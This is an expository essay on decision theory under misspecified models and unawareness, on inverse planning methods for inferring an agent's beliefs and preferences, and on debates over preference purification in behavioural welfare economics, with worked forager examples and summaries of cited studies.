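min over p of [E_p(u) + D(p‖q)/λ],

where E_p(u) is the act's expected utility under the probabilities p. The agent looks for probabilities that would make the act turn out badly, but counts them for less the further they are from q. It then averages these values over its hypotheses. The number λ measures its distrust. When λ is close to 0, only q itself matters and the agent maximises expected utility as usual.

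Lanzani calculates λ from the agent's record, as the average shortfall in log probability between the agent's best hypothesis and the best in a much wider set, divided by a constant c. For the coin watcher, the shortfall approaches 0.087. If c is 0.05, λ approaches 1.74, and the agent values the bet on heads at about −0.11 and refuses it. If c is 0.2, λ approaches 0.44, and the agent values the bet at 0.05 and keeps betting and losing. The agent learns to refuse the bet only if c is below about 0.1. Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, some c makes this rule nearly as good as the safest option when the model is false and nearly as good as the best act when the model is true. The right c varies between problems, so the agent needs some idea of what kind of problem it faces.

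This method is roundabout for a coin, because an agent that can compare its hypotheses with the observed frequency of heads could adopt that frequency instead. The method makes more sense for a central bank, which needs an economic model to predict the effects of policies it has rarely tried.

Lanzani also cites evidence about taxpayers from Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky. About 40 per cent thought of a progressive tax as if it took the same share of every extra dollar, but 20 per cent fewer acted on this belief. People who partly distrust their own simplification would behave this way, though the gap could have other causes.

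Distrust can be hard to tell from preference. Once the coin watcher has settled on 0.7, and while λ stays fixed, the formula ranks bets exactly as expected utility does with a belief of 0.7 and utilities of −e^(−λu). An observer could therefore say that the agent trusts 0.7 but dislikes losses more than its original utilities suggest. We could test which description is right by switching to a coin that does land heads 70 per cent of the time. A distrustful agent would become bolder as its record improved, while an agent that simply disliked losses would stay cautious.

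### Events the agent has no concept of

Suppose that in another valley the berries are as safe as those at home, but someone has set snares under a fifth of the bushes. The forager has never encountered a snare. It knows only two states, "safe" and "poisonous", and two results of eating, a meal and sickness. It expects a utility of 7 from eating. If being caught has a utility of −50, the true average utility of eating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−50) = −4.4.

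Having no concept of a snare differs from giving snares a probability of zero. A forager that gave them a probability of zero would bet against them at any odds, but one with no concept of a snare would not understand the bet. We can't offer it the bet without explaining what a snare is, which would give it the concept.

Savage knew that no agent could list every state that matters. To apply the theory to a whole life, a person would have to choose one policy for everything that might ever happen, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He proposed applying it instead to small worlds, where each state lumps together many states of a larger world and each outcome may involve further uncertainty. In Savage's example, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat owning each car as an outcome. In a larger world, owning the convertible is more like an act, which turns out well if he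 gets a long holiday somewhere warm and badly if he falls ill and needs the money. Savage also found that a person's choices in a small world can satisfy all the axioms and still yield probabilities that conflict with those of the larger world.

The forager maximises expected utility in a small world without snares. We can call its beliefs poor in one respect, because it gives a meal a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But it could not have reached that figure for the right reason by weighing its hypotheses differently, because it has no concept of a snare.

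Bayes's rule doesn't cover the forager's first sight of a snare, because the forager had no earlier probability for snares to revise. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø offered a theory of such cases, whose central principle they call reverse Bayesianism. Ba describes the agent in their theory as self-correcting and able to expand its set of states. The agent takes some probability from the old events to give to the new one, but keeps the ratios between the old ones the same. If the forager gives a snare a probability of 0.2, it divides the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 9 to 1, which gives 0.72 for a safe meal and 0.08 for poison. The expected utility of eating is then −4.4, so the forager leaves the berries.

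The 0.2 is a new judgement that the theory doesn't determine. Keeping the ratios can also be a mistake. If whoever set the snares chose bushes where animals like to feed, finding a snare is a sign that the berries are good to eat, and the forager should raise the odds of "safe" against "poisonous".

### Choosing by memory

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, from 1995, does without states and probabilities. The agent remembers cases, each consisting of a problem, the act it chose and the result. It values an act a in the present problem p at

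V(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r), summed over the remembered cases in which it chose a,

where q is the earlier problem, r is the result and s measures how similar the two problems seem. The zero point of u matters here, unlike in expected utility theory. Results above zero attract the agent to an act, and results below zero put it off.

Suppose the forager remembers eating ten berries at home, nine safe ones worth 10 each and a harmful one worth −20. It judges the valley's similarity to home to be 0.5, where 1 means identical. Eating is then worth 0.5 × (9 × 10 − 20) = 35 and leaving is worth 0, so it eats. If a snare catches it and it escapes, it adds a result of −50 with a similarity of 1. The total falls to −15 and it avoids the berries, even though it had no concept of snares before. It fails at first because it treats the valley as too similar to home. The theory attributes no probabilities to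 the forager, so this mistake is not an incorrect probability, though one could still call it a poor belief.

Formenti reports a related argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. When an agent has neither observed frequencies nor a symmetry in the situation to guide it, any particular prior is to that extent arbitrary, and admitting this may be more rational than picking one for the sake of coherence. One alternative is to rely on similar past cases, but the agent then can't foresee a danger unlike anything in its memory, so the case-based forager also meets its first snare without warning.

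### A place for the unknown

A defender of expected utility can reply that the agent should give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something else. This works well for the coin. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a probability of 1 per cent, treats all chances of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely under it, and splits the rest evenly between 0.2 and 0.7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the catch-all has a probability of about 94 per cent. The agent then gives heads a probability of 0.51 and refuses to pay 0.6 for the bet.

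The catch-all works because the agent could describe the alternatives. It gave every sequence of tosses a definite probability, so evidence could raise its weight. It would still fail if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, because every hypothesis it contains treats the tosses as independent. An unspecified "something else" assigns no probabilities to observations, so the agent can't use Bayes's rule to work out how much a strange observation supports it.

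To choose, the agent also needs a utility for the unknown. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents that know they may be unaware of something, and included the agent's attitude to discovering outcomes it can't yet describe. Suppose the forager gives a probability of 5 per cent to "something else happens when I eat" and divides the other 95 per cent as before. If the unknown outcome has a utility of u, eating is worth 0.95 × 7 + 0.05u = 6.65 + 0.05u. The forager eats unless u is below −133. Two foragers could therefore act differently in the valley because one fears the unknown more, even if they have the same probabilities and the same tastes for every outcome they can name.

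## How can the beliefs and preferences of an imperfect agent be inferred together?

A forager that leaves the berries alone may think they are poisonous, hate being sick, fear something it cannot name, or have made a mistake. Inverse planning is a method for comparing such explanations. The modeller specifies how beliefs and utilities lead to acts, then works out how probable the observed acts would be under each combination of the two. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each combination given those acts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea in cognitive science to a 2009 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who used it to model how people understand each other's actions.

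The rule that maps beliefs and utilities to acts is an assumption about how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we need some such assumption, so we should ask which ones work and how they fail.

### Better acts are more probable

If we assumed that the agent always picks the best act, a single slip would rule out the correct explanation for good. Most modellers therefore use the softmax rule, under which better acts are more probable but no act is impossible:

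P(a) = exp(α EU(a)) / Σ exp(α EU(b)), summed over the available acts b.

The number α measures how reliably the agent picks good acts. If α is 0, it chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the best act. The original forager expects 7 from eating the berries and 0 from leaving them. If α is 0.5, it eats them 97 per cent of the time, and if α is 0.1, only 67 per cent. With α at 0.5, it picks nuts worth 8 over berries worth 7 only 62 per cent of the time, because the rule makes mistakes more common when the options are closer in value.

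Economists have used the same formula, which they call multinomial logit, since the 1970s, but Rawat and Rust point out that economists interpret it differently from AI researchers. Economists usually suppose that a person always picks the best option, partly for reasons that the observer can't see. AI researchers usually treat the randomness as part of how the agent acts, and some treat it as error, but the choices look the same under either interpretation.

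Because α multiplies every utility, a careful forager that cares a little about food behaves just like a careless one that cares a lot. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong α therefore does limited harm, since it scales all the inferred utilities by the same factor and their proportions stay the same. False beliefs cause more trouble because they change the value of some acts and not others.

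### Working backwards from three choices

Suppose we have just met a forager in the valley and want to know what it believes and how much it minds being sick. We consider two possible beliefs (that berries are safe with probability 0.9 or 0.3) and two possible utilities for sickness (−20 or −2), and begin by treating the four combinations as equally probable. We take a meal to be worth 10, nuts to be worth 8 and α to be 0.5. Then we watch three choices:

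1. The forager eats red berries when it could have gone without.
2. It takes nuts when it could have had the berries.
3. It goes without when it could have had some plums, half of which cause the same sickness. We know that it knows this.

After each choice, we multiply the probability of each combination by the probability of that choice under that combination, then rescale the four results so that they add up to 1.

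| Belief that berries are safe | Utility of sickness | Expected utility of berries | After choice 1 | After choice 2 | After choice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −20 | 7 | 37% | 36% | 81% |
| 0.9 | −2 | 8.8 | 37% | 24% | 7% |
| 0.3 | −20 | −11 | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | −2 | 1.6 | 26% | 40% | 11% |

After two choices, the most probable explanation is that the forager knows the odds and hardly minds being sick. Its decision to leave the plums reverses this. A forager that hardly minded sickness would expect a utility of 4 from the plums and eat them 88 per cent of the time, whereas one that hated sickness would expect −5 and leave them 92 per cent of the time. We learn about the forager's utilities from a choice where we know its beliefs, then use those utilities to interpret the choices where we don't. This works only if being sick from a plum is as bad as being sick from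 a berry, so we still have to assume that outcomes keep their value.

### The vegetarian café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied this method to agents whose beliefs can be false and whose preferences can change as a reward gets nearer. The preferences change because of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of utility U after a delay d is worth U/(1 + kd) now. With k equal to 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

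In their main example, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Neither goal explains her route, since she could have got a donut at another branch nearer her starting point and had to stop short of the café to go in. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she plans as if her future self will value things as she does now. They call Beth, who has similar tastes, sophisticated because she foresees the temptation and so takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

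As a made-up example, let a donut be worth 10 and a meal at the café 20 before discounting, with k equal to 1 and delays in minutes. At the start, the café is seven minutes away and worth 20/8 = 2.5, while the nearer donut shop is four minutes away and worth 10/5 = 2, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, the donut is worth 10 and the café, two minutes further on, is worth 20/3 = 6.7, so she goes in. Beth's route to the café takes eight minutes, so at the start the meal is worth 20/9 = 2.2, still more than the 2 for the nearer donut.

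We can infer from Alice's walk that the café must be worth more than 16 to her, or she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and less than 30, or she would have resisted the donuts. Evans and colleagues' program made a similar inference. It started with many combinations of beliefs, utilities, k, α and agent type, all equally probable. Given Alice's walk, it inferred that either her choices were very noisy, or she was naive and valued the café more than the donuts, but not too much more.

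If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The program linked her preference to her belief. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with people. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew all about the restaurants, and saw it go to the café twice before. They thought the best explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation for Beth's. In the second, people saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations (31 people for Alice and 40 for Beth). They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program had the same top three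 explanations. It gave temptation a lower score because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, such as between 16 and 30.

In the third experiment, the agent chose the donut chain twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 59 per cent that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants thought so too. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The human majority is within the 7-point margin of error, though, so this experiment doesn't show that people reliably distinguish an agent's preference from its most frequent choice.

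Even perfect agreement would show only that the program reasons as people do. Alice and Beth are lines on a diagram, so they have no real preferences against which to check the answers. Evans and colleagues also wanted a better standard than human judgement. One option is to study agents whose goals the experimenter already knows, and infer only their beliefs.

### Monkeys and a mismatched cursor

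Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied two rhesus monkeys that used activity in their motor cortex to move a cursor on a screen. Electrodes recorded about 26 neural units (single neurons or small groups) in one monkey and 39 in the other. A computer converted their firing into the cursor's velocity with the formula v = Bu + b, where u lists how often each unit fired and B sets the direction and strength of each unit's effect on the cursor. The monkeys earned water by moving the cursor to one of 16 targets and holding it there. They succeeded nearly every time, usually in under a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

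Golub and colleagues suggested that the monkeys were aiming straight at the target but had a wrong idea of how their neurons moved the cursor. Suppose the computer makes one neuron push the cursor right and a second push it up, but the monkey acts as if the second pushed it diagonally, up and to the right. To reach a target on that diagonal, the monkey fires only the second neuron, and the cursor goes straight up. To reach a target on the right, it fires only the first, and the cursor goes to the target. The same wrong model can therefore send the cursor straight to some targets and off course for others.

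Golub and colleagues estimated each monkey's version of the formula by finding the values under which its neural activity pointed most directly at the targets. They then tested these values on trials they had not used for fitting. The monkeys' own versions accounted for about 65 per cent of the cursor's errors in direction (70 per cent for one monkey and 59 per cent for the other).

There was separate evidence that the monkeys predicted the cursor's movement. They took 100 to 133 milliseconds to react to changes on the screen, so they were always seeing an old position. Yet their commands pointed at the target most accurately when measured from the cursor's actual position, not the one they had last seen.

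Golub and colleagues also considered several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The monkeys knew the formula, but their neurons were noisy | Simulate monkeys that know the formula and have equally noisy neurons | The fitted formula made the errors look larger than the true one did, the reverse of the real data |
| The monkeys could not produce some directions of movement | Look for gaps between the directions they did produce | Gaps were typically under a quarter of a degree |
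| The monkeys lost interest | Look at neural activity on roundabout trials | It still pointed at the target under the monkey's own version |
| The fitting found patterns in noise | Shuffle the neural activity without changing the cursor's path | The fitted formula no longer explained the errors |

When the experimenters changed the computer's formula for one of the monkeys, the version inferred for that monkey gradually moved towards the new formula, and it moved back when they restored the old one. A fixed quirk of the monkey's neurons would not have produced these shifts.

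Still, "belief" may be too strong a word for what Golub and colleagues found. They tried several accounts of how the monkeys tracked the cursor, and all explained the errors about equally well. The 65 per cent therefore mainly reflects information about the intended direction that the motor cortex carried and the computer's formula missed. The monkeys' predictions and relearning make it reasonable to say that they at least acted as if they believed the wrong formula, though a sceptic could attribute the result to a habit of firing in certain patterns.

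The method also failed completely when Golub and colleagues gave it the cursor's movements without the neural activity. They couldn't recover the monkeys' beliefs even though they knew exactly what the monkeys wanted.

### A spacecraft in slow motion

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred people's beliefs without brain recordings by watching them do several tasks with known goals. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with the same physics. The researchers assumed that players follow the softmax rule but calculate expected utility from their own beliefs about the physics. They then searched for the version of the physics that made the players' key presses most probable. The version they found ran more slowly than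 the real game, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity and so kept crashing.

The computer then used the inferred beliefs to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, it used the slower physics to work out where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever thrusters would bring the craft closest to that place in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions, with an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without.

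These results show that the inferred physics was useful, but players may not have believed in it. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because they can't calculate fast enough. Slow typing could have a similar effect, because someone who can't press keys quickly may look like someone who thinks there is plenty of time. Players managed only 18 actions a minute without help, compared with 84 with it. The help also slowed the craft by 30 per cent, and the study compared it only with no help, so a simple brake might have worked nearly as well. Testing such a brake, or asking players to predict where the craft would drift, could show how much the inferred beliefs contributed.

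### Several imperfections at once

Both studies put most of the agent's errors down to its beliefs. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, let an agent be imperfect in three ways and measure each separately. The agent maximises expected utility minus three costs, for departing from its default way of acting, for departing from a neutral view of the world and for making surprising changes to its beliefs. The size of each cost gives a measure of the agent's character:

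- Flexibility is how far it will depart from its default to get a better result. If the default is to choose at random, this gives the softmax rule again.
- Optimism is how far it favours views of the world in which it does well.
- Adaptivity is how readily it changes its beliefs as evidence comes in.

Optimism has the most interesting formula, because it lets desires affect beliefs. If a neutral observer would give a view of the world m the probability σ₀(m), and the agent expects a value of K(m) if m is true, then the agent's own probability for m is proportional to

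σ₀(m) exp(K(m)/β).

Suppose the evidence makes a valley equally likely to be good, with eating there worth 7, or bad, with eating there worth −11. A forager with β equal to 10 believes the valley is good with probability 86 per cent. With β equal to 1,000, the probability is about 50 per cent, so a large β means the agent is nearly neutral.

To see whether separate measures matter, Jarrett and colleagues simulated doctors who could either order a test, which loses 1 point and is right 70 per cent of the time, or announce a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. If half of patients have the disease, two positive tests make it 84 per cent probable, and announcing it then earns an average of 2.9 points. A third positive test raises these figures to 93 per cent and 6.6 points. An unbiased doctor waits for the third test, but two biased doctors announced the disease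 after two positive tests. One was too optimistic and read too much into each result. The other weighed the results correctly but was not adaptive and settled for less evidence.

Standard methods, which infer only utilities and assume that the doctors are rational, could not tell the two apart. They estimated that the first doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the second 2.6 times. The true figure for both was 3.6. The doctors had made different mistakes, but both seemed to care too little about misdiagnosis. When Jarrett and colleagues supplied the true utilities and inferred the biases instead, they could distinguish the doctors.

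An agent may also fail because it doesn't think far enough ahead. Suppose a forager plans only three steps ahead and walks past a gap in a hedge, although going through it would lead to berries five steps away. A modeller who assumes unlimited foresight would conclude that the forager doesn't want the berries or thinks they are poisonous. We could check by moving the gap closer. If the forager now goes through, it wanted the berries all along. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work that tries to separate an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs. One exception they describe is a 2020 study of YouTube comments, which assumes that attention takes effort and infers how much, along with people's utilities.

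*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar approach to people who show a robot how to do a task. It replaces the single α with a separate number for each feature of the task, representing how much attention the person pays to it. If someone carries a cup past a vase without noticing the vase, for example, the robot can't infer from the demonstration whether they would mind breaking it. An ordinary program might conclude that they wouldn't, but this one identifies the neglected features and prompts the person for further demonstrations that cover them.

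### Reading error as desire

Many methods avoid inferring beliefs by assuming that the agent's beliefs are true, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn utilities directly from records of what people did and what happened next also make this assumption, usually implicitly.

If we remove the two false beliefs from the table of the forager's choices, only the combinations with a belief of 0.3 remain. After all three choices, the combination in which the forager hardly minds being sick then has a probability of 95 per cent, whereas the full table gives this attitude to sickness, with either belief, only 18 per cent. A modeller who leaves out the false beliefs therefore mistakes the forager's error for a preference, and a helper that relied on the result would bring it poisonous berries.

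Reddy and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulation where they knew the right answer. A simulated user tried to reach targets on a grid of 49 squares, but it didn't know that its controls were scrambled (pressing "left" might move it down). A standard method that assumed the user understood the controls inferred the wrong goals. The researchers recovered the goals accurately by first inferring the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then using those beliefs to interpret its behaviour on new tasks. Inferring goals and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than this two-stage method.

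Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. This person will seem to want to smoke, and a program that infers that they do may predict their behaviour very well.

### Reading desire as error

A modeller who is too sure of what the agent wants makes the reverse mistake. Suppose the forager knows the odds and hardly minds being sick, but we assume that sickness has a utility of −20 for everyone. After it eats the berries and then takes the nuts, we will be 99 per cent sure that it overestimates how safe the berries are. If it then eats the plums, which it knows are risky, we should suspect our assumption. But because we have fixed the utility of sickness, we can only treat eating the plums as a slip, and we remain 99 per cent sure that the forager is wrong about the berries. A helper relying on this result would keep taking away food that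 the forager wanted.

Reddy and colleagues warn that if they infer a person's beliefs from only one task, they can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals prevents this, because a player who expects every key to lead to one landing site cannot also expect it to lead to the other eight.

Assuming a goal is safer in some settings than in others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about the best direction to serve. Few people would dispute that assumption. Jarrett and colleagues made a more doubtful one when they analysed real decisions about whether to order brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They set the cost of a scan at 1 and the value of reaching a confident diagnosis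 at 2.5, then inferred the clinicians' optimism, measured by β. For all patients together, β was 3.86, but it was 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor and 2,265 for those over 75, which suggests that clinicians were less optimistic about these patients. But clinicians may instead have thought a diagnosis mattered more for some patients than for others. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it gives every diagnosis the same value. Jarrett and colleagues present their results only as "as-if" interpretations of behaviour.

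### Loosening the assumptions

Researchers have recently tried to rely less on the modeller's choice of rule. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that even a slightly wrong rule can badly distort the inferred utilities. It proposes training a program to infer utilities directly from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the utilities are already known. This should work as long as people make the same kinds of mistakes on new tasks as in the examples, which is doubtful if the new tasks are unfamiliar.

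Other researchers use language models to build the explanation. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes which beliefs, goals and observations might matter in a situation, tests the proposal by inverse planning and revises it if necessary. *Who Knows What* (2026) lists several other systems that combine language models with inverse planning, including some where the language model estimates how likely someone with given beliefs and goals would be to act in a certain way. These systems can handle stories and videos that would take a person a long time to turn into equations. But the language model's estimates become part of the assumed rule, and they may be wrong too. An alternative is to train a neural network to guess mental states without any explicit rule, but *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) warns that such networks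 may learn shortcuts that give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

Inferring beliefs and utilities together remains difficult. *MA-UITD* (2026) studies groups of interacting agents, first estimating what the agents expect and then inferring their utilities. It leaves joint inference for future work and warns that its estimates are unreliable for situations the agents never entered.

Watching an agent in several environments can help reveal its utilities, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently. But the proof applies to an agent that knows how both environments work, and an agent that has just arrived in one of them usually doesn't. We could wait until it has learned how the new environment works before using its choices there to infer its utilities. Or we could infer its utilities from its choices in a familiar environment, where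 its beliefs are probably accurate, and then use its early mistakes in the new one to infer what it expected there.

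## Is there a coherent set of preferences beneath an agent's mistakes?

Methods that infer utilities from imperfect choices assume that the agent has a utility function to find. The simulated doctors certainly had one, because the modellers wrote it down and then added the biases. The general assumption is

choice = coherent preferences + errors.

An agent's errors may be false beliefs, inattention, weak self-control or random slips. If the agent has coherent preferences beneath these errors, we can find out what it wants by removing them. The "poor beliefs" answer also assumes such preferences, since we say that the forager wants meals without sickness and that its only error is its estimate of 0.9. If an agent has no coherent preferences, correcting its beliefs will not uncover any.

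### Removing the errors

When economists judge what is good for people, they rely on the assumption that a coherent set of preferences lies beneath people's mistakes. They have traditionally inferred a person's preferences from choices and measured welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied. This doesn't work when the choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a free mug and could sell it back. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although everyone faced the same decision about whether to leave with a mug or with money. One of the figures may be a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show which.

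Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what people would have chosen without their errors, and use that as the measure of welfare. Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Its best-known users are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who advocate "nudges", changes in how options are presented that steer people towards better choices. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In their main example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Sunstein and Thaler recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves".

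The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose a version that fits the forager well. They infer a person's beliefs from bets for money and compare them with the actual frequencies. If the two differ, they conclude that the person's beliefs are mistaken and work out what the person would have chosen with correct ones. The forager's bets would reveal its estimate of 0.9, but the actual frequency for the valley's berries is 0.3, and a forager who knew this would leave them alone.

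Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about medical gambles, but the answers break the axioms of expected utility theory. The doctor first fits cumulative prospect theory to these answers. In this theory, people replace probabilities with "decision weights" and count losses more heavily than gains. The doctor then puts the true probabilities back, removes the extra weight on losses and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

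### Joe in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They argue that there is no psychological evidence for such an agent. The division some psychologists make between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2 doesn't provide that evidence. System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

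Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit at the cafeteria, whichever is more prominent, and would even pay a little extra for it. To find out what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he will feel Joe's inclination towards the more prominent item, and no principle of sound reasoning forbids him to follow it. His choices could then depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

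SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit would hardly be a preference that Joe already has, even if a defender insisted that a rational agent must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner is imaginary and would have to choose arbitrarily, and we may be unable to discover which he would pick.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. One example is a household that accidentally picks a more expensive energy tariff when competing suppliers sell exactly the same product. We can call this an error because price gives us a ranking of the tariffs that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but we have no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

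The same difficulty arises with risk. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, which Savage discussed in this version:

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Let the three prizes have utilities of 1, v and 0. Preferring gamble 1 requires v to be greater than 0.1 + 0.89v, so 0.11v must be greater than 0.1. Preferring gamble 4 requires 0.11v to be less than 0.1, so no utility function allows both preferences.

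Savage made these choices himself. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. After considering the other 11, he decided that he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4, and he concluded that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but point out that someone else could reflect just as carefully and change the other preference instead.

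Bleichrodt and colleagues' method would give a definite answer, but that answer can depend on a small difference in the fitted utilities. Suppose the decision weights for chances of 10, 11 and 99 per cent are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.91. If v is 0.80, gamble 2 is worth 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.20 = 0.77, less than gamble 1's 0.80, and gamble 3 is worth 0.16, less than gamble 4's 0.19. The person therefore makes the usual choices, gambles 1 and 4, and would also make them if v were 0.93. But when we replace the weights with the true probabilities, the person should take gambles 2 and 4 if v is 0.80, and gambles 1 and 3 if v is 0.93.

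The correction treats people as if they had false beliefs about the odds. But the experimenter tells them the odds, and someone told that the chance of winning nothing is 1 per cent will say that it is 1 per cent. Infante and colleagues conclude that expected utility theory roughly describes which gambles people choose but doesn't explain how they reason. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor uses the method only to tidy the data. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without supposing that the person lives at only one.

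### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, recounts Hausman's example of someone who cares about their health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets every binge. Hausman thinks we can tell from these facts that the person would prefer fruit to cake if they were rational. He sees no need for an inner agent, because the evidence comes from the person's ordinary concerns and regrets.

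Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that by an inner agent they mean only an assumed capacity to form consistent judgements, and that Hausman's argument still needs this assumption. In their version of the story, Joe values both his health and life's small pleasures. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets buying cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Joe's answer about which of these moods reflects his true self may depend on where we ask him.

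Hausman's example is convincing if the person regrets the binges in every setting, including just after enjoying one. Infante and colleagues describe a different person, who sometimes regrets indulging and sometimes regrets holding back. We could find out which kind Joe is by questioning him in many places and at different times of day.

Beck offers a more general defence. A person's purified preferences are those they would have if they met the requirements of structural rationality, which are rules of consistency such as transitivity. These rules concern how a person's attitudes fit together, not the process that produced them, so we can say what someone would prefer if they were consistent without supposing that a consistent reasoner is hidden inside them. Beck also assumes that people themselves endorse the rules, so economists are not imposing them.

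This seems to answer the charge about psychology. However, Joe could become consistent by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit, and the rules do not determine which.

### Attitudes too vague for a utility function

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants that people ought to have the precise preferences that expected utility theory requires, but argues that their desires are often too vague or unsettled to determine what those preferences should be.

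Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat, and we show them a long row of flats, ordered from tacky to tasteful. Each differs from the next by a detail as small as one ornate door handle. No single detail makes a flat tasteful, so the person is indifferent between neighbours, yet they clearly prefer the last flat to the first. Expected utility theory requires them to prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, but their desire for tastefulness doesn't determine where.

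People may also have no exact rate at which they trade one good thing for another. Thoma imagines someone choosing among three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

A person who counts advantages has circular preferences: they prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. We can't always avoid the problem by calling the person indifferent. If they were indifferent between C and D, adding one square metre to D would make it better. But for many people, there is a range of sizes over which nothing in their attitudes settles whether D is better than C.

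Attitudes to risk can be unsettled in the same way. Someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's problem can become consistent by being either more or less cautious. Thoma hypothesises that often no psychological fact determines which change would better reflect the person's attitude, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

The fallacy is to infer that because people ought to have precise preferences, economists can measure their welfare precisely. Parents ought to choose a name for their baby, but it doesn't follow that the baby already has one. This argument applies more widely than Infante and colleagues' objection because it also covers Beck's account, which has no inner agent. The problem it raises also differs from that of telling the original forager from the hardy one. Both foragers have definite beliefs and utilities, though their choices may not reveal them, whereas a vague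 agent may not have exact utilities at all.

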